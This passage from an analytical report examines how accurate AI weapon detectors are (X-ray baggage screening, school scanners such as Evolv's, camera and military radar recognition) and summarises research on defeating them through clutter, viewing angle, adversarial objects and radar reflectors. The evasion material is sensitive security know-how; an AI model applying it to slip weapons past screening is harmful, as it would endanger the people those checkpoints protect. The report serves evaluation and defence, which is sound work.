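| Nuctech | Smiths | 94 | 88 |

Changing scanners did almost no harm to accuracy, and the detector trained on Nuctech images did better on Smiths images than the detector trained on Smiths images. Other architectures were more affected by the change. A RetinaNet trained on Nuctech images had an average precision (AP) of 66 for knives on the Smiths scanner, compared with 73 for a RetinaNet trained on Smiths images.

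In the same paper, Gaus and colleagues also tested the detectors on bags containing L-shaped metal pieces, much like brackets, scanned on a third make of machine. They made 200 of these images and another 200 of bags with real weapons. The detectors' false alarm rates, which had been below 0.4% on the two original collections, were between 5% and 21% on the bags with metal pieces. The detector with the lowest rate found only 40.5% of the real weapons. The most accurate detector found 81% of them and raised false alarms on 11.5% of the bags with metal pieces.

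Gaus and colleagues attribute the poor results to the metal lookalikes. The lookalikes explain the false alarms, but they were in different bags from the real weapons, so they cannot have caused the detectors to miss a gun. The most accurate detector found over 99% of the weapons in its original collection but only 81% in this test. That drop must have another cause, most likely the change of scanner and packing. If so, the good results in the table depend partly on which two scanners the team compared.

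A larger comparison points the same way. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, ran ten detectors on six public datasets under uniform conditions, because earlier papers had used different splits and measures. Averaged over the six datasets, the detectors' mean average precision (mAP) ranged from 73.4 to 82.6. No type of detector was best everywhere. The dataset made more difference than the choice among the leading detectors, as these four show:

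| Dataset | What it tests | mAP, lowest to highest detector |
|---|---|---|
| SIXray | guns, knives and tools in metro bags | 82.7–90.6 |
| OPIXray | knives and scissors under other objects | 79.0–92.8 |
| PIDray, hidden part | twelve kinds of item, deliberately hidden | 67.8–80.4 |
| EDS | everyday objects on an unfamiliar scanner | 41.6–65.3 |

For EDS, the detectors were trained on images from one of three scanners and tested on images from another, in all six possible combinations. The scores may be lower than the 2019 results because the objects differ. EDS contains no guns, and its ten classes include plastic bottles, lighters and umbrellas. Cani and colleagues found that dense objects are generally easier to detect than light ones, and a steel pistol may look much the same from scanner to scanner while a bottle does not. However, knives were among the hardest objects in EDS, which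 weakens this explanation. The comparison also includes no scores for detectors tested on the scanner they were trained on, so it does not separate the effect of changing scanners from the difficulty of the objects.

Results for guns were inconsistent. They were among the easiest objects to detect in SIXray and among the hardest in PIDray, the only other dataset of the six that includes them. PIDray's items are smaller in the image, and in one part of the dataset people had deliberately hidden them. This may partly explain the difference, but quoting a single figure for "gun detection by X-ray" could still mislead.

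Cani and colleagues added three modules that other researchers had designed for X-ray images to a standard YOLO detector. All three lowered its average score, from 79.9 to about 73.5, although their designers had reported gains with older detectors. Replacing the 2023 version of YOLO, a general-purpose detector, with a 2025 version made a negligible difference.

The test images also contain weapons far more often than real bags do. The original SIXray collection holds 1,059,231 scans from metro stations, and fewer than 1 in 100 contain a prohibited item. The version in the comparison has 11,401 images, which is about the number of scans in the original known to contain one. Removing the ordinary bags makes the test quicker to run, but it also removes nearly all the chances for a false alarm.

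### Records from schools

Schools in Baltimore provide a rare count of alarms in daily use. They have scanners from Evolv, an American company, at the entrances of 27 high schools. Students walk through without emptying their pockets. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, officials told a city committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert, nearly always because of a laptop, a can or a drink container. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 156 per school. (The bag of chips that brought police to a Baltimore student in 2025 set off a camera system, not one of these scanners.)

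The scanners found no weapons in the school year before the hearing, and one BB gun in the year then under way. At 14,000 entries a morning over 180 school days, they screen about 2.5 million entries and produce 750,000 alerts a year. A school official said the system seemed to be acting as a deterrent. That may be right, but the record would look the same if students had never brought weapons in, or if the scanners had missed the ones they brought.

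In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint accusing Evolv of false claims, including that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used the knife to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives and produce more false alarms, and that they might need more staff.

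This is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in the ten photographs, and here both kinds of error have real consequences. The way the scanner works makes the trade-off worse. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that the machine uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of objects. The complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights organisation EFF, says that "the only things that Express scanners detect are metallic". A laptop contains much more metal than a small knife, so a setting that catches the knife will tend to catch the laptop too.

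The FTC's case ended in a proposed settlement, so no court tested these allegations at trial. The settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's interim chief executive said in a statement quoted by Government Technology that the company had appreciated the chance to demonstrate the system to the FTC. But the Baltimore figures came from the school system itself, and an alert rate of 30% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the scanners ignore harmless belongings.

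A trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had a similar problem with a different sensor, a Wi-Fi detector called Wi-AI made by the company CurvePoint. In a March 2026 press release, CurvePoint (2026) said Wi-AI detects both concealed and visible threats and announced a contract with another school district. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that installation at Hempfield began in December 2025 and that the school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026.

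The launch did not happen. The software confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Such mistakes are to be expected when a signal is too coarse to carry an object's outline. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive blamed environmental conditions and said that Hempfield was a test site and that the company was not supporting any operational deployments for now. The school went back to its existing walk-through detector.

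A 95% accuracy target is strange for weapon detection in schools, because accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and almost everyone who enters a school is unarmed. If 1 person in 10,000 carries a weapon, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, even though it misses every weapon.

### How many alarms are right

To judge an alarm, a guard needs to know how likely it is that the person who set it off really has a weapon. That depends on three quantities: the base rate p, which is the share of people who are armed; the detection rate d, which is the share of armed people who set off an alarm; and the false alarm rate f, which is the share of unarmed people who do. Bayes' theorem combines them:

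share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator counts the armed people who set off alarms, and the denominator counts everyone who does. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is armed, and that the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. Among a million people:

- 100 are armed, and 95 of them set off an alarm
- 999,900 are unarmed, and about 1,000 of them set off an alarm
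- 95 / (95 + 1,000) = 0.087

About 9% of the alarms are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but it scans so many unarmed people that false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. The next table changes one quantity in this example at a time.

| Armed people | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
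| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Detecting every weapon would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it a great deal. Half of the alarms are correct when the false alarm rate is about equal to p·d, which here means one false alarm per 10,500 unarmed people. The proportion of people who are armed matters just as much. At a door where 1 person in 100 is armed, nine in ten of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but almost none would be where 1 in a million is.

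The 30% row uses the alert rate from Baltimore. The base rate there is unknown, but one BB gun in well over a million entries gives no reason to think it is as high as 1 in 10,000. The formula also shows that a detector can look much more accurate in a test where guns are common. About half of the clips that Das and colleagues used contained a gun, and 89% of the alarms were right. With the same error rates and a gun in 1 clip in 10,000, fewer than 0.1% of the alarms would be right.

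The alarm in the first example is still useful. It raises the chance that a person is armed from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12, which is ample reason to look inside a bag but a much weaker reason to send armed police. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000.

For cameras, the answer also depends on what counts as one decision, so a percentage without a unit is close to meaningless. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame is very different from 0.1% per person. A camera that checks one frame per second checks 86,400 a day, so at 0.1% per frame it would raise about 86 false alarms a day. Real systems would merge some of these, because a detector that mistakes a broom for a weapon in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

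### Missing numbers

The public records from these systems do not contain enough to fill in the formula. Baltimore's officials gave the number of entries and alerts, but nobody knows how many weapons passed unnoticed. The FTC's 50% is a false alarm rate at one school after a change of setting, and there is no detection rate for that setting. For Hempfield, there is only the superintendent's remark. ZeroEyes gives the total number of guns its camera system identified, but not how many harmless objects the software flagged or how many guns it missed.

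A useful disclosure would state the detection rate for each kind of weapon and the false alarm rate, both at the setting customers use. Otherwise a company can quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a less sensitive one, although no single machine achieves both. The disclosure would also have to state whether alarms include everything the software flags or only what a human reviewer has confirmed. If a reviewer rejects 99 of every 100 false findings, counting only confirmed alarms makes the false alarm rate a hundred times lower, but someone still has to review the findings.

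The tests do not need to be large. Scanning about 3,000 unarmed people without a false alarm would be good evidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the probability of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Baltimore's scanners process more than four times that many people every morning. Similarly, 59 passes with a weapon and no misses would be good evidence of a detection rate above 95%. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use, so 59 passes with the same pistol in the same pocket would not be enough.

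Companies have a reason to keep some of this secret. A list of the knives that a scanner misses at each setting would help anyone planning to bring one in. This reason is weaker for false alarm rates, which visitors can observe by standing near the entrance. A company could still give the sensitive figures to an outside body that tests the equipment and publishes only whether it passed, much as European airports rely on common evaluations of security equipment.

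Outside testing has to be independent, though, and a buyer may find that hard to check. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's statement, the complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

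Because of these gaps, we can't tell whether current commercial systems are better or worse than the detectors in the published tests. A company may well have trained on far more footage than any university has, including footage from its customers' cameras, which could remove much of the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar images. It may equally have tuned its system on staged demonstrations, which did little to improve the detectors in CCTV-Gun. A school can answer part of the question by recording every alert for a few weeks before relying on the system, and by having staff carry test objects through the doors at unannounced times.

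## Hiding a weapon from X-ray and camera detectors

In ordinary tests, a detector misses a weapon by accident, because of a bad angle, a crowded bag or a dim picture. A person hiding a weapon tries to cause a miss on purpose. One way is to cover the weapon or surround it with clutter, so that the sensor doesn't record a clean outline. Another is to change the weapon's form or the angle from which it is seen, so that the image is clear but doesn't resemble the weapons in the training images. A newer way is to leave the weapon exposed and add something to the scene that a computer has optimised to lower the detector's score.

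These methods require different things of the attacker. Covering a weapon requires some knowledge of the sensor but almost none of the software, because a coat blocks an ordinary camera but does very little against X-rays. Changing the view requires control over how the weapon lies when the sensor records it, and a dismantled weapon can't be used until someone reassembles it. An optimised addition requires a detector to compute it against, the means to make it as a real object, and control over where that object ends up.

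### Cover and clutter

Some of the best evidence on covering weapons comes from the X-ray dataset described in *PIDray* (2022). The collectors put guns, knives and ten other kinds of prohibited item into the bags of people passing through inspection at airports and stations. One part of the test images shows a single prohibited item per bag, another shows several, and the last shows items that the collectors had deliberately hidden. Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors, and all of them did worse on the hidden items than on the single ones. Their mean average precision (mAP) was 11 to 20 points lower, and 15 points lower on average.

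Overlap with other objects seems to explain only part of this. The OPIXray collection grades its images by how much other objects cover the knife or scissors. The same ten detectors scored 1.2 to 4.9 points lower, about 3 on average, on images with severe or complete cover than on those with little or none. The formula for two objects in an X-ray beam suggests why. The wrench in the earlier example let through 14% of the beam, and under the laptop it still let through 14% of what the laptop had passed. Its edge therefore stayed in the picture, though the difference in brightness across it fell from 86% of the full beam to 32%. Complete shielding would remove the edge, but Liu and colleagues point out that staff would easily notice the shield.

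The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in more than the amount of cover. OPIXray contains only blades, and Liu and colleagues describe its images as artificially synthesised. For PIDray, people packed real bags. Someone hiding a knife in a bag may combine cover, clutter and an awkward angle without thinking of them as separate methods.

Even the hidden part of PIDray probably understates how well a determined person could hide a weapon. As described, the collection involved no detector, so the people hiding the items could not learn which attempts had failed and try again. They also had only 2 to 15 items of each kind, so the same pistol may well appear in both the training and the test images, which would make it easier to detect than an unfamiliar one.

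Detectors have improved on hidden items, but the gap remains. On a stricter average, which also requires closely fitting boxes, the best detector in the PIDray paper scored 74.5 on single items and 53.0 on hidden ones. The best on hidden items in the 2025 comparison scored 83.7 and 68.5. (Cani and colleagues used a smaller version of the collection, so part of the improvement may come from the images.)

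Software designed specifically for overlapping objects has not closed the gap either. *Prohibited Items Segmentation via Occlusion-aware Bilayer Modeling* (2025) presents one such model, which ranked first on 10 of 12 overall measures but had "no clear advantage" on hidden objects. The paper attributes this to a competing model's use of special image processing to find them. Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *DERA*, added a separate stream of edge information to an existing detector and gained 3.1 points on PIDray, which is useful but small next to the 15-point gap. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*, still call reliable detection under severe clutter and overlap an open challenge.

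### A different view or form

The effect of viewing angle shows up in tests that compare one X-ray view with two. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) describes a prototype, funded by the US Transportation Security Administration, on a scanner that records each bag from two nearly perpendicular directions. The average precision (AP) was:

| Type of item | One view | Two views |
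|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 94.7 | 98.4 |
| Blunt weapons | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Sharp objects | 78.6 | 93.5 |

The software was the same in both columns. The team counted an item as found in both views if the detector found it in either, and added up the false alarms from both. In one example, the detector missed a folding knife in one view, where its profile was very small, but found it in the other, where its profile was clear.

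If a detector missed a weapon in 10% of views and the misses were independent, it would miss the weapon in both views of a two-view scanner only 1% of the time. Real misses are not independent, since a crowded bag is crowded from every side. But an angle that hides a flat object in one view tends to expose it in a perpendicular view, so hiding a weapon by angle alone is much harder with two views, and harder still with computed tomography, which uses many.

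According to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), human inspectors rely on two views to recognise partly hidden items, but detector research has largely overlooked the second. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2024) introduced a dataset with 353,646 labelled objects in 12 categories and reported improvements of up to 24.7% from a second view. The largest gain was for umbrellas, so it is little direct evidence about weapons, but it suggests that single-view scores, which make up most published results, understate what software could do on a machine that records two views.

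There is less evidence on how changing an object's form affects detection. Cani and colleagues graded the objects in their six collections by geometric complexity and found that those with moving parts or dense internal components tended to be harder to detect. The grading was rough, and it compared different kinds of object rather than the same object in different states. A proper test would scan the same guns whole and in parts, in the same bags. The shortage of training images showing gun parts is a good reason to expect lower accuracy, but the size of the drop is unknown.

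Weapons in camera footage often appear small and partly covered, so a detector may miss an armed person who made no attempt to hide the weapon. A miss alone is therefore poor evidence of deception.

### Searching for a change that lowers the score

An optimised addition works differently, because the attacker uses the detector itself to find the change. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, give a general form for physical attacks on systems that watch people. For a detector, it amounts to this:

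choose a to minimise E[S(a, c)] + P(a)

Here a is the alteration, and c is the set of conditions under which the sensor records the object, such as distance, angle, lighting and the position of other objects. S(a, c) is the detector's score for the object under those conditions, and E is the average over the conditions that might occur. P(a) is a penalty for alterations that nobody could make or that would look too strange.

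A computer solves this in small steps. It simulates the altered scene under many conditions, runs the detector on each one, and calculates how a slight change in the alteration would affect the score. It then makes the changes that lower the average score and repeats the process. This closely resembles training, except that the computer adjusts the input instead of the network, and does so to increase errors rather than reduce them.

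The division between a and c determines how strong the attack can be. The attacker picks the best value for everything they control, but has to accept an average over everything else. Suppose an object in a scene can end up in any of four positions, and the detector gives these scores for two possible alterations:

| Alteration | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
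| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the attacker can choose the position, alteration A in position 1 is far better, with a score of 0.1. If the position is random, the formula selects B because its average score is lower. But with a threshold of 0.4, B raises an alarm every time, while A escapes one time in four. A lower average score therefore does not guarantee a higher chance of escaping, and the attacker may not know the threshold.

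Calculating how the score responds to small changes normally requires access to the numbers inside the network. A test that gives the attacker this access is called white-box. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks it and usually computes the alteration against a substitute detector, hoping it will also work on the real one. This sometimes succeeds, because detectors trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. Someone facing a commercial system would normally be in the black-box position and unable to check the result in advance.

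### Why pixel changes fail in X-ray images

The earliest adversarial examples were digital. Researchers changed each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the neural network mislabeled the image. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such changes usually fail in the physical world because printing loses fine detail, and lighting, lenses and movement alter the rest. Physical attacks on cameras therefore use larger, visible patterns.

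Printed patterns don't work against X-ray detectors either, because ink of any colour barely absorbs X-rays. A layer of ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with an attenuation coefficient of 0.2 per centimetre, reduces the beam by about 0.02%. In an image with 256 brightness levels, each step is about 0.4% of the full range, so the ink changes the reading by roughly a twentieth of a step.

An attacker who cannot edit the scanner's files has to change what the beam passes through by putting a real object in the bag. This is much more restrictive than a digital attack because the attacker cannot set each pixel separately, and everything else in the bag also affects the image.

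### The X-Adv experiment

Liu and colleagues tested whether an attack can succeed under this restriction. Their method, X-Adv, simulates how a scanner would image an added object, which lets a computer optimise the object against a detector. The object may not overlap the prohibited item in the image, so the blade remains as exposed as before, unlike in tests of covering.

In the digital part, the researchers inserted simulated objects into OPIXray images. In this white-box test, they used the same detector for optimisation and scoring. They also inserted plain, unoptimised objects. SSD is a general one-stage detector, while DOAM and LIM are designed for X-ray images.

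| Detector | mAP, original images | mAP, plain objects added | mAP, optimised objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

The plain objects lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, roughly the effect of some extra clutter. The optimised ones lowered them by 42 to 53, so most of the loss came from the optimisation rather than the extra objects in the bag. The effect varied by type of blade. With DOAM, AP fell from 96 to 65 for one type and from 81 to 9 for another.

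For the physical part, the team optimised objects against one DOAM detector, made them, packed them in boxes with blades and everyday belongings, and ran the boxes through a commercial scanner. They then scored the 80 scans with detectors trained separately on new images.

| Condition | DOAM, mAP | Faster R-CNN, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Objects in chosen positions | 33.2 | 24.7 |
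| Objects shifted and turned slightly | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Objects placed at random | 76.2 | 75.6 |

With the objects in their chosen positions, the attack worked about as well as in simulation, where it gave 30.3 for DOAM and 27.2 for Faster R-CNN. Making the objects evidently did not limit the attack, at least for a research team with its own scanner. The team had optimised the objects against DOAM, but they also worked on Faster R-CNN, which has a rather different design.

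The attack weakened as the attacker lost control of the scene. DOAM lost 58 points with the chosen positions, 40 when those positions shifted slightly, and 15 with random placement. In the formula, position then becomes something the attacker has to average over instead of choosing.

Some of those last 15 points may not be due to optimisation. The physical results include no scans with plain objects, which alone caused a drop of up to 12 points in the digital test. The contents of a real bag shift when someone lifts it or lays it on a belt, so the results for slight shifts and random placement reflect ordinary conditions better than the 33.2 figure does.

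The team also scanned 210 other arrangements of blades and belongings, each with and without added objects. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7 to 27.5 at the strongest setting. This makes it less likely that the result from 80 scans was a fluke, but it isn't an independent replication, because the team, scanner and types of blade were the same. No other group appears to have published one. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still cited X-Adv as their example of a physical attack on X-ray detectors.

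### How far the X-ray result reaches

mAP can fall without the detector missing more weapons. The main version of X-Adv was designed to make the detector assign any wrong label, and a knife labelled as scissors lowers the score even though it would still stop the bag. A second version was designed to make the detector treat the blades as background. It lowered DOAM's mAP less, to 38.8 instead of 23.1, but caused more misses (1,632 instead of 1,274, in a test set of 1,776 images). These counts use a strict threshold of 0.8, at which a detector would probably miss some blades without any attack. Still, the second version is more dangerous at a checkpoint despite its smaller effect on mAP, so mAP alone is a poor way to compare such attacks.

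None of the attack tests included a gun. The effect may extend beyond blades, because objects optimised on a collection containing items such as lighters and liquids still reduced DOAM's mAP for knives to 29.4. However, the attack had little effect on large objects. The AP for laptops stayed at about 95, probably because a small addition leaves most of a large object's image unchanged. A pistol is smaller than a laptop but usually bulkier than a knife, and these results do not show whether the attack would affect its detection more as it did for knives or for laptops.

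Only the scanner was commercial, although the paper says at one point that the team attacked a commercial inspection system. The maker's detection software was a trade secret, so the team used research detectors, which may be more or less robust than a company's software. The team also scored each picture separately, whereas an installed machine might combine two views, and an object optimised for one view might not work in the other.

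Liu and colleagues say that a real attacker would still find it difficult to get through because human inspectors help check luggage. This protection depends on the checkpoint. A screener who looks at every image could still notice an exposed knife, but if screeners see only the images that trigger an alarm, a successful attack on the software would also bypass them. The team reported its findings to two suppliers of inspection systems and an airport user, along with retraining methods that recover part of the lost accuracy.

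### Patterns worn in front of cameras

Many more attacks have been published for ordinary cameras, but most of the work on surveillance concerns person detectors. Nguyen and colleagues organise their survey around detecting, identifying and tracking people and recognising their actions, not around detecting weapons.

*PBCAT* (2025) briefly reviews the history of attacks on person detectors. Thys and colleagues made the first printable patch that causes a detector to miss the person carrying it. A flat patch works only while it faces the camera, so later researchers developed repeating textures that work from several angles. Others constrained the optimisation so that the patterns resemble ordinary camouflage clothing and attract less attention from people.

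*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches on seven detectors using two collections of photographs. The patches worked best against the architecture they were made for, where mAP became extremely low. Most of the tests inserted the patches digitally into existing photographs, though the paper also includes a physical demonstration. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) extends the idea to infrared cameras, but again for detectors of people.

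Moving people are difficult to hide in this way. Cloth folds, the wearer turns, the light changes, and a second camera may record the same person from another side. Video also gives the detector repeated chances. If a pattern caused a miss in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, the wearer would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going undetected for 10 frames and about a 0.5% chance for 50. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real probability falls more slowly, but results from single photographs can still greatly overstate how long someone would stay undetected on video.

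### From people to guns

No one appears to have published a test of an optimised pattern against a camera-based gun detector. Gun detectors often use the same architectures as person detectors, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and learn in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report that adversarial examples occur across all machine learning models. Gun detectors are therefore unlikely to be immune.

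The results for people don't show how large the effect would be for a gun, partly because a gun has much less room for a pattern. At the 83 pixels per metre of the earlier camera example, a 40 cm square pattern on a shirt covers about 1,100 pixels, while the side of a 20 by 12 cm pistol covers about 170, some of them hidden by the hand. At that distance, the camera would blur most of the detail in a pattern on the gun. X-Adv shows that an addition beside an object can also lower its score, so the gun's small size doesn't rule out an attack. But that result comes from X-ray images of boxes, not from footage of moving people.

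A system that fails to detect a person may still detect the gun. A detector trained only on guns scores the gun separately, and a pattern optimised to hide people may not change that score. The handgun detector by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues uses information about both the body and the gun. It first estimates the body's position to find the hands. If it fails to find the person, it has no hands to check, so an attack on that step could hide the gun as well. Once it has found the person, however, it can use posture as evidence even when the gun's outline is unclear. Testing would be needed to show which effect matters more.

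Simple methods probably matter more against cameras than any optimised pattern. A coat is enough to hide a gun, and detectors already do poorly on visible guns in unfamiliar footage of real crimes. Optimised additions matter more against X-ray, because ordinary cover stops so little of the beam, but they require control over the scene that an attacker may not have when the bag is moving.

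## Hiding military vehicles from automatic target recognition

A tank is in some ways much easier to recognise than a pistol. It is about 35 times as long, no hand covers it, and nobody can take it apart and still use it. Several kinds of sensor can detect it, because its engine is hot, its corners reflect radar and its crew transmits by radio. Paint that breaks up its outline for a camera barely changes its radar image.

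Distance removes much of this advantage. In the MSTAR radar images, recorded from an aircraft about 5 km away, each pixel covers 0.3 m of ground. A tank hull 7 m long and 3.6 m wide therefore spans about 23 by 12 pixels, not much more than the 17-pixel pistol in the camera example. The radar may also image the tank from any side.

The software also has a lot of ground to search. At this resolution, a 10 km by 10 km area contains about 4 million patches the size of a tank. If the software mistakes one empty patch in 100,000 for a vehicle, it raises 40 false alarms.

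A military opponent also has more time and money than a smuggler. Someone carrying a knife through a checkpoint gets few chances to practise, but an army can photograph its own vehicles from the air, scan them with its own radar, and observe which ones the enemy hits.

### Why scores on MSTAR are so high

Lemeire and colleagues trained five networks on MSTAR, and each correctly identified between 98.8% and 99.7% of the test images. The task is easier on MSTAR than it would be in the field. Each image shows a single vehicle near the centre, so the software doesn't have to find it. In the selection they used, all the images of each vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions. A classifier could therefore learn features of the ground around the T-72, and it never has to recognise another T-72 with different equipment on the hull.

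The viewing angles are also very close together. For some vehicle types, 299 images from one vertical angle cover the full circle, about 1.2° apart. Seven of the ten types appear from only two vertical angles, 2° apart. If the team split the images into training and test sets at random, almost every test image has a near-duplicate in the training set, much like neighbouring frames of the same robbery video.

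Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) describe a more realistic test in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. They used a version of MSTAR that places the vehicles in larger radar scenes, and their detector had to find each vehicle as well as name its type. A commander who wants to know what is in a valley needs both. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 57, which is much lower than 99% accuracy but not directly comparable with it, because the two scores measure different things.

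Lemeire and colleagues considered several newer public radar collections and found that they lack repeated views of the same scene from many angles, which a study of viewing angle needs. Research on deceiving radar software therefore still relies heavily on images from the 1990s.

### An Air Force test with a different sensor

Accuracy can fall sharply when the view changes, even if nobody is hiding anything. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental target recognition program, as recounted by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first processed slanting views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time.

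The 90% in the title was the program's confidence score, not a measured result. Suppose the program makes 100 detections, each with a confidence of about 0.9, and 25 of them are right. A threshold of 0.8 accepts all 100, so 75 of the alarms are false. A threshold of 0.95 rejects all 100, including the 25 real missiles. Operators normally adjust the threshold to trade misses against false alarms, but that would not have worked here.

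The case has become a standard example of military AI failing, and some retellings overstate it. Military Times, which dates it to 2021, says the program scored 25% in "real conditions", but Simpson described a test. He also didn't say how many images the test used or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the score. Simpson blamed the training data. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are hard to get, so developers increasingly train on artificial images.

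Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images, is already in service. It identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Any measured effect of deliberate deception has to be judged against this drop, because the software can lose half its accuracy without any deception.

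### Reflectors in a simulated radar image

Most research on deceiving radar recognition uses corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar pulse back towards its source and appear as bright points. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, but SAIPAS, a method by Lemeire and colleagues, does not. The viewing angle then becomes one of the conditions c that the attacker has to average over in the general formula for an optimised attack.

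The simulation starts with real MSTAR images of a vehicle from many directions. For each direction, a physical model calculates how a set of reflectors would return the radar pulse, and the software processes that echo into an image as a radar system would. It adds the result to the real image and runs the classifier. A search algorithm then keeps the reflector arrangements that cause the largest average error, combines and varies them, and repeats the test.

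The main measure is the fooling rate. It counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the change, and gives the share of them that it labels wrongly afterwards. Against AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, the results were:

| Reflector arrangement | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random, viewing angle unknown | 7.4% |
| Optimised on a few widely spaced views | 37.0% |
| Optimised on closely spaced views | 69.1% |
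| Optimised for one known viewing angle | up to 99.2% |

The random arrangements covered the same range of directions as the optimised ones, so the gap between 7.4% and 69.1% is good evidence that the optimisation caused most of the effect. The 99.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the team tested each arrangement on the same image it had used to optimise it. When the attacker knew the angle only to within 45°, the rate was 47.3%, though this test used fewer reflectors than the main one.

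The 69.1% rate also depended on the number of reflectors, rising to 82.2% with more and falling to 40.7% with fewer. The choice of search algorithm mattered almost as much. Before further tuning, four algorithms given the same amount of computation produced rates from 35% to 64%, so a better search might find more effective arrangements.

These are white-box results. Arrangements optimised against AConvNet also fooled another network, AlexNet, at a rate of 76.9%. Other pairs of networks gave lower rates, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool. However, all five networks were trained on MSTAR, and an attacker who has to guess what an enemy's training images look like would probably do worse.

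A classifier that mislabels a vehicle may still recognize it as armed. The test counts any wrong label as a success, even if a T-72 is labelled as a T-62, which is also a tank. Eight of the ten types in MSTAR are armed vehicles, and the other two are a bulldozer and a truck. Lemeire and colleagues don't break the errors down by label, so the share of armed vehicles that were labelled as unarmed is unknown. The classifier also has no label for "nothing there". The attack is designed only to change the vehicle's label, and its reflectors might make the vehicle easier to find for a separate program that searches for bright man-made objects.

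No one has tested the method on a real flight, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated any attack of this kind on radar recognition. Their physical model of a single reflector agrees well with measurements, but the simulation leaves out radar waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also leaves out places where the hull would block the radar's view of a reflector, which may make the attack look more effective than it is. The reflectors' brightness is also partly an assumption, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale.

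In real use, the attacker would also need good estimates of the radar's technical specifications and would have to place every reflector precisely. The simulated arrangement may put a reflector where it blocks a moving part or the crew's view. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, the arrangement is no longer optimal and someone has to realign the reflectors. The team didn't simulate small placement errors, which had a large effect in the X-ray experiment.

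### RAND's argument for ordinary camouflage

The RAND researchers argue that such practical difficulties are typical. They conclude that optimised attacks meant to hide something endanger US military systems less than the academic literature suggests, because an enemy usually has cheaper and more effective ways to hide it. They tested the idea on cameras, radar and voice recordings.

For the camera test, they put optimised patterns on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had full access to the three detectors. When they inserted the patterns digitally, the detection rate fell almost to zero. The printed patterns also disrupted the detectors, but only below about 100 feet.

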